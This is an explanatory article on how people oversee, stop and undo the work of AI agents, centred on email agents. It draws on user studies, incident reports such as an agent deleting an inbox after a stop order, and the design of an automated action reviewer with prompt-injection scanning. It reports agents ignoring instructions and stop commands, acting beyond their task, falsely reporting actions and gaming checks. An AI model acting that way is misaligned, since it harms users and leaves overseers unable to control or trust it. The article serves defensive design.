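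Only 0.3% of the actions in the coding sessions matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Software could list each of these and summarize the rest. In a mailbox, it could show every sent message and permanent deletion in full, above a one-line summary of archived newsletters.

### Pizza, tuna and aquarium tickets

Shortening a trace makes it easier to read, but it may not help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents.

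In the first study, participants ran three tasks in Magentic-UI at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, person and agent together often ended up with the wrong result:

| Task | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

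In the one failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The log recorded only the agent's own account of what it had done. An email product can avoid this error by counting the messages in the archive and the sent folder itself instead of repeating the agent's count.

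The aquarium errors were harder to spot because the agent had filled gaps with guesses. In six attempts it couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

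Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some who had doubts did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another, noticing that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes, decided that five was enough. That may have been sensible, since one missing recipe mattered little. A user who sees that the agent has left a few newsletters in the inbox might reasonably make the same choice.

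### Summaries of steps and summaries of assumptions

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short paragraph with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

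| Type of summary | Right when the agent was wrong | Right when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Paragraph with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best, but the evidence is weak. The figures in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each summary was also paired with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

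Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows a sensible series of steps but doesn't show what went wrong inside one of them. For example, "Read lease, check end date, draft reply" is a sensible way to answer a landlord, even if the agent opened last year's lease.

A list of assumptions makes that kind of mistake visible. For example, it can show that the agent took the moving date from a 2025 lease, and a tenant who signed a new lease in 2026 will see the problem. But several participants found the specification confusing because it didn't follow the order of events. They went back to the full trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the linked paragraph.

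### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested an interface that combined the most useful parts of these designs. The interface showed the requirements and assumptions, and clicking one scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot in the full trace. A green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers to web research questions, four with this interface and four with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

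| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the averages Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers; they caught the same number of errors as before.

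The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, a measure of how large an effect is compared with the ordinary variation between results:

g = correction × (average with new interface − average with ordinary trace) / standard deviation

Participants who caught an error did so about 41.2 seconds faster with the new interface. Their times had a standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds, so the raw effect is −41.2/61.7, or about −0.67. Correcting for small samples brings it to −0.65. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The effect on overall accuracy was 0.18, which is negligible, and the effect on confidence when participants missed an error was 0.85.

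With so few people, all of these estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals for time and accuracy include zero, so the new interface may have had no effect on either. The interval for misplaced confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so it barely excludes zero.

The green ticks may help explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a tick. One participant said the tick made the system seem completely certain. Participants also tended to check things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

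Participants could search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so a person checking an inbox between meetings might catch fewer errors with either display.

Saving time is still worthwhile, because people may check more often when each check is quick. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar gain from a different display. Eight participants took an average of 90 seconds to answer questions about what an agent had done, compared with 145 seconds using an existing dashboard. But those participants knew what to look for, whereas a user checking an email agent has to find out whether anything is wrong at all.

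### When the work looks finished

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied errors that give no outward sign. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a visible failure, which made the supplied tests fail and display a comment about the problem, and in the remaining two it contained a silent error, and the tests passed. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee correct code.

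Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 errors they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the error. So asking users whether they are sure before they approve an email would probably reveal little about whether they have checked it.

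Most participants did check something. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate how much a member owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose the error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers traced how far people got in the 71 cases:

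- In 65 cases, they did more than run the required tests.
- In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task.
- In 35, they produced evidence that could reveal the error.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they went on to fix the error. They fixed two more by other routes.

Participants most often missed the error because they made general checks that could not have revealed it. An email user would do the same by rereading a draft for tone and spelling when the mistake is in the moving date. In five cases, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not recognise what it meant, like the drivers who looked at an obstacle and still hit it.

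Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. People who found an error then had to repair it, so the gap doesn't prove that reading for longer improves detection. But they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with more reading and thinking. Disabling a product's "Send" button for a minute would slow users down but wouldn't necessarily make them think more.

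Knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that for an inbox, knowing the correspondence may matter more than knowing the agent. But a tenant who knows when they are moving may still be no better than a beginner at judging a clause about repairs.

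People also improved during the session, fixing 28% of the silent errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers had shown them how well their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

### How long a visible failure keeps people alert

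A failed test gives people an obvious reason to look more closely. Dissanayake and colleagues asked whether that extra care carries over to the next task. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

If the effect is real, a single success is enough to make people less watchful. But the 9% comes from only six people, and two more fixes would have raised it to 27%. The researchers call the result suggestive. Across all the silent errors, participants did about as well before they had seen a visible failure (39%) as after (40%).

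*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that people who had experienced a type of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who only thought it could happen. These ratings don't show that the first group would catch more errors.

In email, a visible failure might be a message that bounces because the agent misspelled an address. That would be a good time to show the user the other messages from the same run, while they still have a reason to be suspicious. A reply with the wrong moving date won't bounce, and the user may not notice the error until the landlord answers.

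### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

Grunde-McLaughlin's second and third studies, like Dissanayake's, dealt with finished work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, came closer to studying live watching. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

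The supervision was a simplified form of watch mode. Participants watched a recording of Operator at work and could pause it or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Letting the video run counted as approval.

The paper's text reports that supervision improved avoidance of the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its published rates show an improvement in only 10. In four tasks, everyone avoided the manipulation with or without supervision, and in the other two, avoidance was lower with supervision. Each rate comes from only about 11 people.

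Some of the improvement may be due to the agent rather than the person watching it. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the manipulation on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those five were also the sites where supervised participants did worst:

| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
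| Confusing wording | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to share information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised or hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Watching still helped on most of these sites. Participants often stopped a task without recognising the manipulation, because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. But when the decision was left to them, they frequently gave in to the manipulation, so an agent that asks at the right moment still depends on a person who can see what is wrong.

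Watching also narrowed people's attention. When participants supervised the agent, 66% of their answers reported noticing no manipulation, compared with 59% when they worked alone. When supervising, they tended to look only at the item the agent had chosen, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. "I did not even see other ones," one said of the alternatives. Similarly, someone watching an email agent answer a landlord's message could overlook the unread message below it, in which the landlord corrects the date.

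The layout added to the problem. The agent's written plan appeared in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Tang and colleagues recommend putting explanations and highlights on the web page itself, next to what they describe. Their participants used fictional personal details and had nothing at stake, and none of the tasks involved an inbox. But a person watching a real mailbox beside a chat panel would also have to divide their attention.

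### An email laid out for checking

No study has tested how best to display an agent's email to the person who has to approve it, but the experiments suggest what the display should contain. One example is the reply to the landlord, in which the agent has written that the tenant will move out by March.

The recipient line should show the full address and whether the user has written to it before. That would let the user spot a message addressed to the wrong Maria without remembering anyone's address. Each attachment should appear with its name and a preview of its first page, because "lease.pdf" could be this year's lease, last year's or somebody else's. The software should take these details from the message itself, as it does for an accurate approval card.

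Marking changed text helps when the user has already read an earlier version. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something they hadn't asked it to. For example, the tenant might ask for a friendlier opening, and the agent might also change "May" to "March". If the changes weren't marked, the tenant would probably read the new opening and skim the rest. Marking the new month makes it hard to miss.

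When the agent has written the whole message, all the text is new, so marking new text would not help. The display could instead highlight commitments, such as dates, amounts and promises, and show where each came from. A note beside the sentence might read "Assumed from the end date of your lease. No email mentions a move." The tenant can then see that the agent guessed and has a specific claim to judge.

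Such notes can also help users notice preferences they hadn't thought to state. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that people often gave an agent incomplete instructions and discovered a preference only when they saw the agent go against it, for example by choosing the wrong brand of toothpaste. A tenant who asked for a reply may realise on reading the draft that they don't want to commit to a date yet.

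The display should use ticks and labels such as "Sent" sparingly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log has verified. For email, "Sent" should appear only after the mail service has accepted the message, and a tick should appear beside the moving date only if something other than the agent's own account supports that date. Otherwise the product would repeat the problem in the Microsoft study, where green ticks accompanied false confidence.

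The 300 newsletters need a different treatment, because nobody will read 300 subject lines carefully. *Babysitting AI Agents* recommends organising a trace by the user's goals instead of by time, so "clear the inbox" and "reply to the landlord" would be separate groups. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes a display called VibeTrace that lets the user move from an overview of each task down to single actions and shows failed actions in red. This only helps with failures the software has recognised. The letter from the tax office would look like any other archived message, because the archiving itself succeeded.

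So the display also needs to put unusual cases first, such as senders the user has replied to or messages that aren't newsletters at all. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could pick out the decisions in an agent's work that a user should verify, and find the evidence for each. In one example, a coding agent's cleanup risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. Arranging the evidence by activity improved the models' results in most tests, but the tests covered software projects and did not measure whether those results helped people make better decisions.

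Highlighting some details can also draw attention away from errors elsewhere. If the display marks the recipient, the attachment and the moving date, the user may check those three and skim the sentence in which the agent agrees to pay for repainting the flat.

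## Stopping the agent in time and undoing mistakes

After a user notices that an agent is deleting the wrong messages, the agent keeps deleting until the user reacts and it stops. The damage depends on how long stopping takes, how fast the agent works, and how much the user can undo.

### Where the seconds go

The delay has four parts:

delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to find the control + time for the agent to halt

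The number of messages lost is the delay before the agent stops divided by the time it spends on each message. Suppose an agent starts deleting messages the user wants to keep, one every 2 seconds. The user notices after 20 seconds, then takes 5 more to decide it is a mistake, find the stop button and press it. In those 25 seconds, the agent deletes about 12 messages.

The numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows what matters:

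| Change to the example | Delay | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 seconds | 12 |
| User stops the agent twice as fast after noticing | 22.5 seconds | 11 |
| User notices twice as fast | 15 seconds | 7 |
| User spends a minute in another tab first | 85 seconds | 42 |
| Agent deletes 50 messages at a time, every 2 seconds | 25 seconds | 600 |
| Agent deletes all 300 messages in one action | Makes no difference | 300 |

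In this case, a better stop button saves one message, while a display that reveals the error sooner saves five. Neither helps against a single bulk action, because the agent finishes before the error is visible.

Agents that call tools are especially likely to act in bulk. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool call combines many clicks into one step, which makes the agent faster and its work easier to log but also makes each mistake more damaging. A single click can do just as much damage if it confirms emptying a folder.

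Twenty seconds may also be optimistic. People who caught errors in the Microsoft study of web research took about four minutes, although they were judging finished answers. An agent deleting one message every 2 seconds would delete about 120 messages in four minutes.

### How quickly drivers take over

Nobody has published comparable timings for people stopping an email agent, but researchers have timed drivers taking back control from automated cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, prompted 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was roughly four and a half seconds for drivers who had been monitoring the car and six for those who had been reading a newspaper.

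These times correspond to the 5 seconds in the email example rather than the 20. The car's prompt had already alerted the drivers and shown them what to do, and the controls were in front of them. A user supervising an agent usually gets no alarm, because software that could recognise the mistake could have blocked it. They have to notice the error themselves, and the stop button may be in another window or on another device.

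The spread in times matters as much as the median, because a designer who allowed everyone six seconds would give about half of the newspaper readers too little time.

Drivers still need time to regain stable control after they take hold of the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that this took around 35 to 40 seconds after the automation handed over. Stopping an agent is easier than taking over the steering, because a halted agent does no further harm while the user works out what happened. That is a good reason to offer a one-click pause that leaves every other decision for later.

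### The inbox its owner could not save

Summer Yue's delay in stopping OpenClaw in February 2026 had a different cause. She knew at once that the agent was wrong to delete her email, but she had no working control within reach.

Yue posted screenshots of what she tried. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, describes her pleading with the agent by instant message and ordering it to stop while it went on deleting. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that after she stopped it in person, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Fortune (2026) reported that her post had close to 10 million views, no doubt partly because she works on AI safety at Meta.

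The first of two instructions to fail was her original request to wait. Yue wrote on X that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which made the agent lose the instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out "don't action until I tell you to", the model continues as if the user had never written it. Her small test inbox may never have filled the available space, which would explain why she saw no sign of the problem during weeks of good results there.

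Other users have also lost instructions this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could cause them to. In 28 of the reports, an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, and in 38 the agent ignored an instruction. A better model might fix the second problem but not the first, because a model can't follow an instruction that is no longer in its context.

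Compaction doesn't explain why Yue's orders to stop failed, since she had only just sent them. A chat message to an agent is more input text for the model, and some software holds new messages until the current run ends. Even if the model receives the message immediately, it may misinterpret it or continue with its plan, and any command it has already issued will still run. The public accounts don't establish which of these happened in Yue's case.

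### A stop control outside the model

With an enforced stop, the program that carries out the model's commands stops running them when the user presses the button, whatever the model produces next. It can also cancel the command in progress if the mail service allows that. Michael and Roesner make the same distinction in their survey of permission systems, classing reliance on an agent's "best-effort compliance" as having no known enforcement mechanism.

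Agents sometimes fail to stop even when they try to. *Babysitting AI Agents* paraphrases a Reddit user's account of a coding agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times but remained stuck in a loop. The model produced the right words for stopping, but nothing outside it acted on them.

For an email agent, the stop button has to work on every device the user can start or follow a task from. Yue could message OpenClaw from her phone, so she could have used a stop button there too. The user can also revoke the agent's access in the mail account's settings, which works even if the agent's software has frozen. This doesn't work for an agent that controls a browser on the user's computer, because that agent looks like the user to the mail service.

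Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop what it has set up. If it has created a filter that forwards mail from the bank, the mail service keeps forwarding it after the agent stops. A stop screen should therefore list any filters, scheduled messages and sharing permissions the agent has created, with a way to cancel each one.

### Which failures leave time to react

*Babysitting AI Agents* offers a broad view of what users want to stop. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to find descriptions of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts, and sorted them into 23 categories and seven groups:

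| Group | Share of failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Time and resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | It ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan |
| False accounts | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | It does something outside the task |
| Social conduct | 6.8% | It is overconfident or flatters the user |
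| Exposed information | 2.5% | It reveals private data |
| Gaming the check | 1.9% | It passes a test without doing the job |

For the largest group, a user doesn't need to stop the agent quickly. If the agent runs in circles, it wastes money and time, but stopping it a minute late does little further harm. But if it exposes private data, it may do all its damage in one step.

The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate these failures. The more serious they judged a type of failure, the harder they expected it to be to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). The failures they considered both severe and hard to spot included taking a consequential action without asking and giving a false account of the work. These ratings are expectations, not measured detection rates, but they suggest that users take longest to notice the failures where delay does the most harm.

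The shares in the table don't measure how often each failure happens. They come mostly from programmers who had something to complain about, and they were unrelated to what the 73 users had experienced. Only one of the 14 people asked about exposed information said they had experienced it, but others may have had leaks they didn't discover.

The researchers asked users how they would respond to such failures. The most common answer was to change the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of the longer-term remedies suggested by people who had experienced the failure. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. A clearer instruction may well prevent a misunderstanding. Changing permissions is the better remedy when the agent loses or ignores an instruction, but experiencing a failure seems to have made people less likely to suggest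 it.

### How often people interrupt

Coding agents provide the best data on how often users step in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn is the work between one user message and the agent's next stop.

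Anthropic interprets this as users changing their method with experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may set longer tasks, which give them more opportunities to interrupt each turn, and people who dislike supervising agents may give up before they reach 750 sessions. Experienced users still left about 91% of turns alone, and The Decoder read the figures less favourably, saying that these users "don't intervene much more often".

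The interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users catch, because users also interrupt for other reasons. Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or correcting something. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) provide figures from outside the company in *SWE-chat*, a study of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished.

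Part of the reason is speed. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, less than the 25-second delay in the email example, so in many turns the agent would finish before a user could stop it. But the developers also had little need to hurry. Only 59% of the code the agents produced ended up in the version developers saved, and developers deleted much of the rest. A user who reads an email ten seconds after the agent has sent it can't undo a mistake by deleting it.

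The two studies differ on how often the agent itself stops. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found such questions in only about 3% of turns. The developers in the Baumann study were early adopters who chose to take part, and the two research teams may have counted questions differently. Until someone resolves this, designers shouldn't assume an agent will stop when it is unsure.

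Rates per turn are also hard to apply to a browser, where one turn can contain a few clicks or hundreds. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* counts each period in which the user takes control and divides that count by the number of actions in the task. If a user takes over twice during a task of 100 actions, the frequency is 0.02. The researchers also recorded how much users intervened, when, and whether they handed control back, which distinguishes brief corrections from cases where the user gave up on the agent.

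### Noticed at once, but still lost

A fast reaction doesn't help if the agent has already destroyed the only copy of the data. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and the rest pointed out flaws without showing any damage. In the first two groups, users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the report made this clear. But where the report indicated whether the user could recover, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair.

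Reports like these exaggerate both figures, because people are more likely to post about a loss they saw and couldn't fix than about one they quickly repaired, and they can't post about damage they haven't found. Even so, the reports describe many users who noticed the problem quickly and still lost their files.

In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. It recognised the harm and apologised in only the remaining 21%.

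Zhong and colleagues responded by building YoloFS, a file system named after the "YOLO mode" in which users let an agent run without approvals. Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself. Snapshots record the state after each command, so the agent or the user can return to an earlier state. YoloFS also asks the user before any action that nobody can reverse, such as reading a password file.

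YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command secretly did damage. One command was supposed to check code for style errors but deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the other. With YoloFS, it received a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage in eight tasks without help. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of those, the command copied a project to a new location and then deleted the original. Claude noticed the deletion but considered it normal.

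The real files were safe in all 11 tasks because the changes were still waiting for approval. But no person took part, so the test doesn't show whether a user would have rejected those last three changes. A deletion that looks normal to the agent may also look normal to its user.

Staging spared users some interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and succeeded about equally often. These figures exclude the final review, where users now have to focus their attention.

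### Buying time in a mailbox

Email services already contain several of these protections in simple forms. They differ most in what happens when the user doesn't look:

| Design | If the user never checks |
|---|---|
| Draft instead of sending | The message stays unsent |
| Delayed sending | The message goes out when the delay ends |
| Trash instead of deletion | The service eventually deletes the message for good |
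| Limit on bulk actions | The agent waits after the first batch |
| Snapshot of the mailbox | The agent's changes remain |

Drafts are the safest choice for replies, because if the user isn't paying attention, the reply is delayed instead of being sent with a mistake. A landlord, for example, can usually wait until evening for an answer. The drawback is that the user has to open and send every message, and someone with 20 drafts waiting may start sending them unread, just as people approve prompts without reading them.

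Delayed sending suits messages that should go out even if the user is busy. Gmail's Undo Send holds a message for at most 30 seconds, which would leave the user in the email example 5 seconds to spare. It was designed for people who have just pressed "Send" themselves and know what they wrote. A user who checks the screen every half hour needs a delay of at least that long and a list of the messages waiting to be sent. Only some messages need this delay. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its business customers' agents took were irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. The share would be higher for an agent that handles correspondence, but most of its actions would still be reading, sorting and drafting.

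The software should give the agent a tool for moving messages to the trash but none for emptying it. Gmail keeps messages in the trash for only 30 days, and a user might not notice that a letter from the tax office is missing until the following spring. Archiving would be safer still, and it clears the inbox just as well.

The trash also mixes the agent's deletions with the user's own, so after a bad run the user needs a button that restores everything the agent deleted during that run and nothing else. The software can provide one if it records each message's folder, labels and read status before changing them. This record takes up little space because it doesn't include the messages themselves. It would also have made it possible to restore the labels removed in bulk during OpenAI's early Operator trial.

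Restoring a whole file system from a snapshot can wipe out changes the user has made since, so the software should reverse only what the agent did. In a mailbox, this also avoids losing track of messages that arrived during the run. The agent must not be able to alter the snapshots. Zhong and colleagues observe that developers' usual version-control tool stores its history in an ordinary folder, which an agent can delete along with everything else.

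Limits on bulk actions help when the agent acts too fast for the user to stop it. If the program that runs the agent's commands pauses after 20 deletions, the user can lose no more than 20 messages before the pause, however slow they are to notice. Pausing after every 20 would interrupt a job of 300 newsletters 14 times, so it might be better to pause once, after the first batch, and let the user approve the rest together. The first batch should be a varied sample, because the 20 newest messages may all be newsletters, while a tax letter that the agent has mistaken for one is two years older.

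Limiting the agent's speed gives the user time to stop it without the agent having to ask questions. At one message every 2 seconds, 300 newsletters take ten minutes. The delay hardly matters to a user who is doing something else, but it matters a great deal to one who has to watch.

### The address that stayed out

The Guardian reported that Meta's agent Muse gave out a man's address and a buyer then visited his house. No after-the-fact remedy would have helped him. The agent needed only one message, so there was no run to interrupt. Even if he had deleted the message from his account or restored a snapshot of his mailbox, the buyer would still have known the address. People can change a leaked password and banks can replace a card number, but moving house is not a practical way to fix a leaked address.

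A draft or a delay could have prevented the visit, but only if the user had read the reply and recognised that the address shouldn't be there. He might not have, because sellers often do have to tell buyers where to collect an item. The problem was when the agent gave the address and whether the user had agreed, and the text of the message might not have shown either.

The surest protection would have been not to give the agent the address, or to have the software hold any outgoing message containing it until the user confirmed that this buyer should receive it.

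## Handing checks to fixed rules and a second model

A program can hold every message that contains the user's home address by searching the text, but deciding whether a particular buyer should have the address takes judgement. A product can interrupt its user less often by applying fixed rules to the clear cases, sending the rest to a second model, and asking the user only about cases that neither settles. Anthropic has published the most detailed description of this approach, which it uses in the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code.

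### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order of checks, in which the first one that applies decides:

1. Claude Code compares the action with the user's own rules. A "deny" rule stops it, an "ask" rule produces an approval prompt, and an "allow" rule normally lets it run. Auto mode suspends "allow" rules that are broad enough to permit almost any command.
2. Actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review.
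3. Nearly everything else goes to the automated reviewer, which decides before the action runs.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the second stage looks at the same information and reasons before it decides. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of them, and the two together blocked 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that took 300 correct actions in an inbox would run into about one mistaken block. Adding the second stage also raised the share of errors missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

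The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate scanner checks that material and warns the agent if it finds a likely prompt injection.

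This protects the reviewer but also limits the information it has. A reviewer that receives only a command to move message 4,812 to the trash can't determine whether the message is a newsletter or a letter from the tax office.

### What it blocks, and when it gives up

Most of the default block list covers software actions, such as destroying files that existed before the session or changing who has access to a system. One rule that applies directly to email blocks messages that give other people sensitive details, unless the user's own message authorised sharing those details with that recipient. A rule like that would have covered the address Muse gave to a buyer.

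Anthropic divides the rules by whether the user can override them. The reviewer should never approve sending private data to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The user can override most other blocks, but only by naming the exact action. By the same logic, a general request such as "clear my inbox" would not authorise permanent deletion.

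After a block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 correct actions to get twenty mistaken blocks, so reaching the limit usually has another cause. Anthropic says the most common one is that the reviewer lacks information about the user's systems.

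Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude to wait for their review. The reviewer treats such a limit as a reason to block an action, but it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if compaction removes the message. Summer Yue's agent lost her instruction in the same way. A "deny" rule survives compaction because the software stores it outside the conversation.

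### From code to mailboxes

On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, auto mode lets a tool marked "Needs approval" in a connected service such as email run without a prompt unless the automated check flags the action. So for users who start in auto mode, Claude no longer asks by default before it sends a Gmail message. Enterprise customers still start with manual approval in most places.

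Users who want a prompt every time can set a tool to "Always ask", and Anthropic gives sending email as an example. Their answer then replaces the automated check for that tool. That seems a poor choice, because the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. It would be safer to run the check first and show its warning in the prompt.

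In every mode, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* bars Claude from making purchases or permanently deleting emails in the browser, whatever the user has allowed. When Claude operates a browser, the reviewer can also see the latest screenshot, which may supply some facts missing from the command alone. Anthropic still advises users to stay close or switch to manual approval for work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name, and sending such messages is much of what people want an email agent for.

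### The comparison of real sessions

The experiment with paid testers used planted commands, so Anthropic also examined real coding sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

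Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm at that level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures show that serious unrequested harm occurs in sessions with manual approval, but not that auto mode causes less of it, because Anthropic did not assign the modes at random. Auto mode was not yet the default, so its users had chosen it, and some people choose a mode according to how dangerous the job is. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both methods are equally good at preventing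 it.

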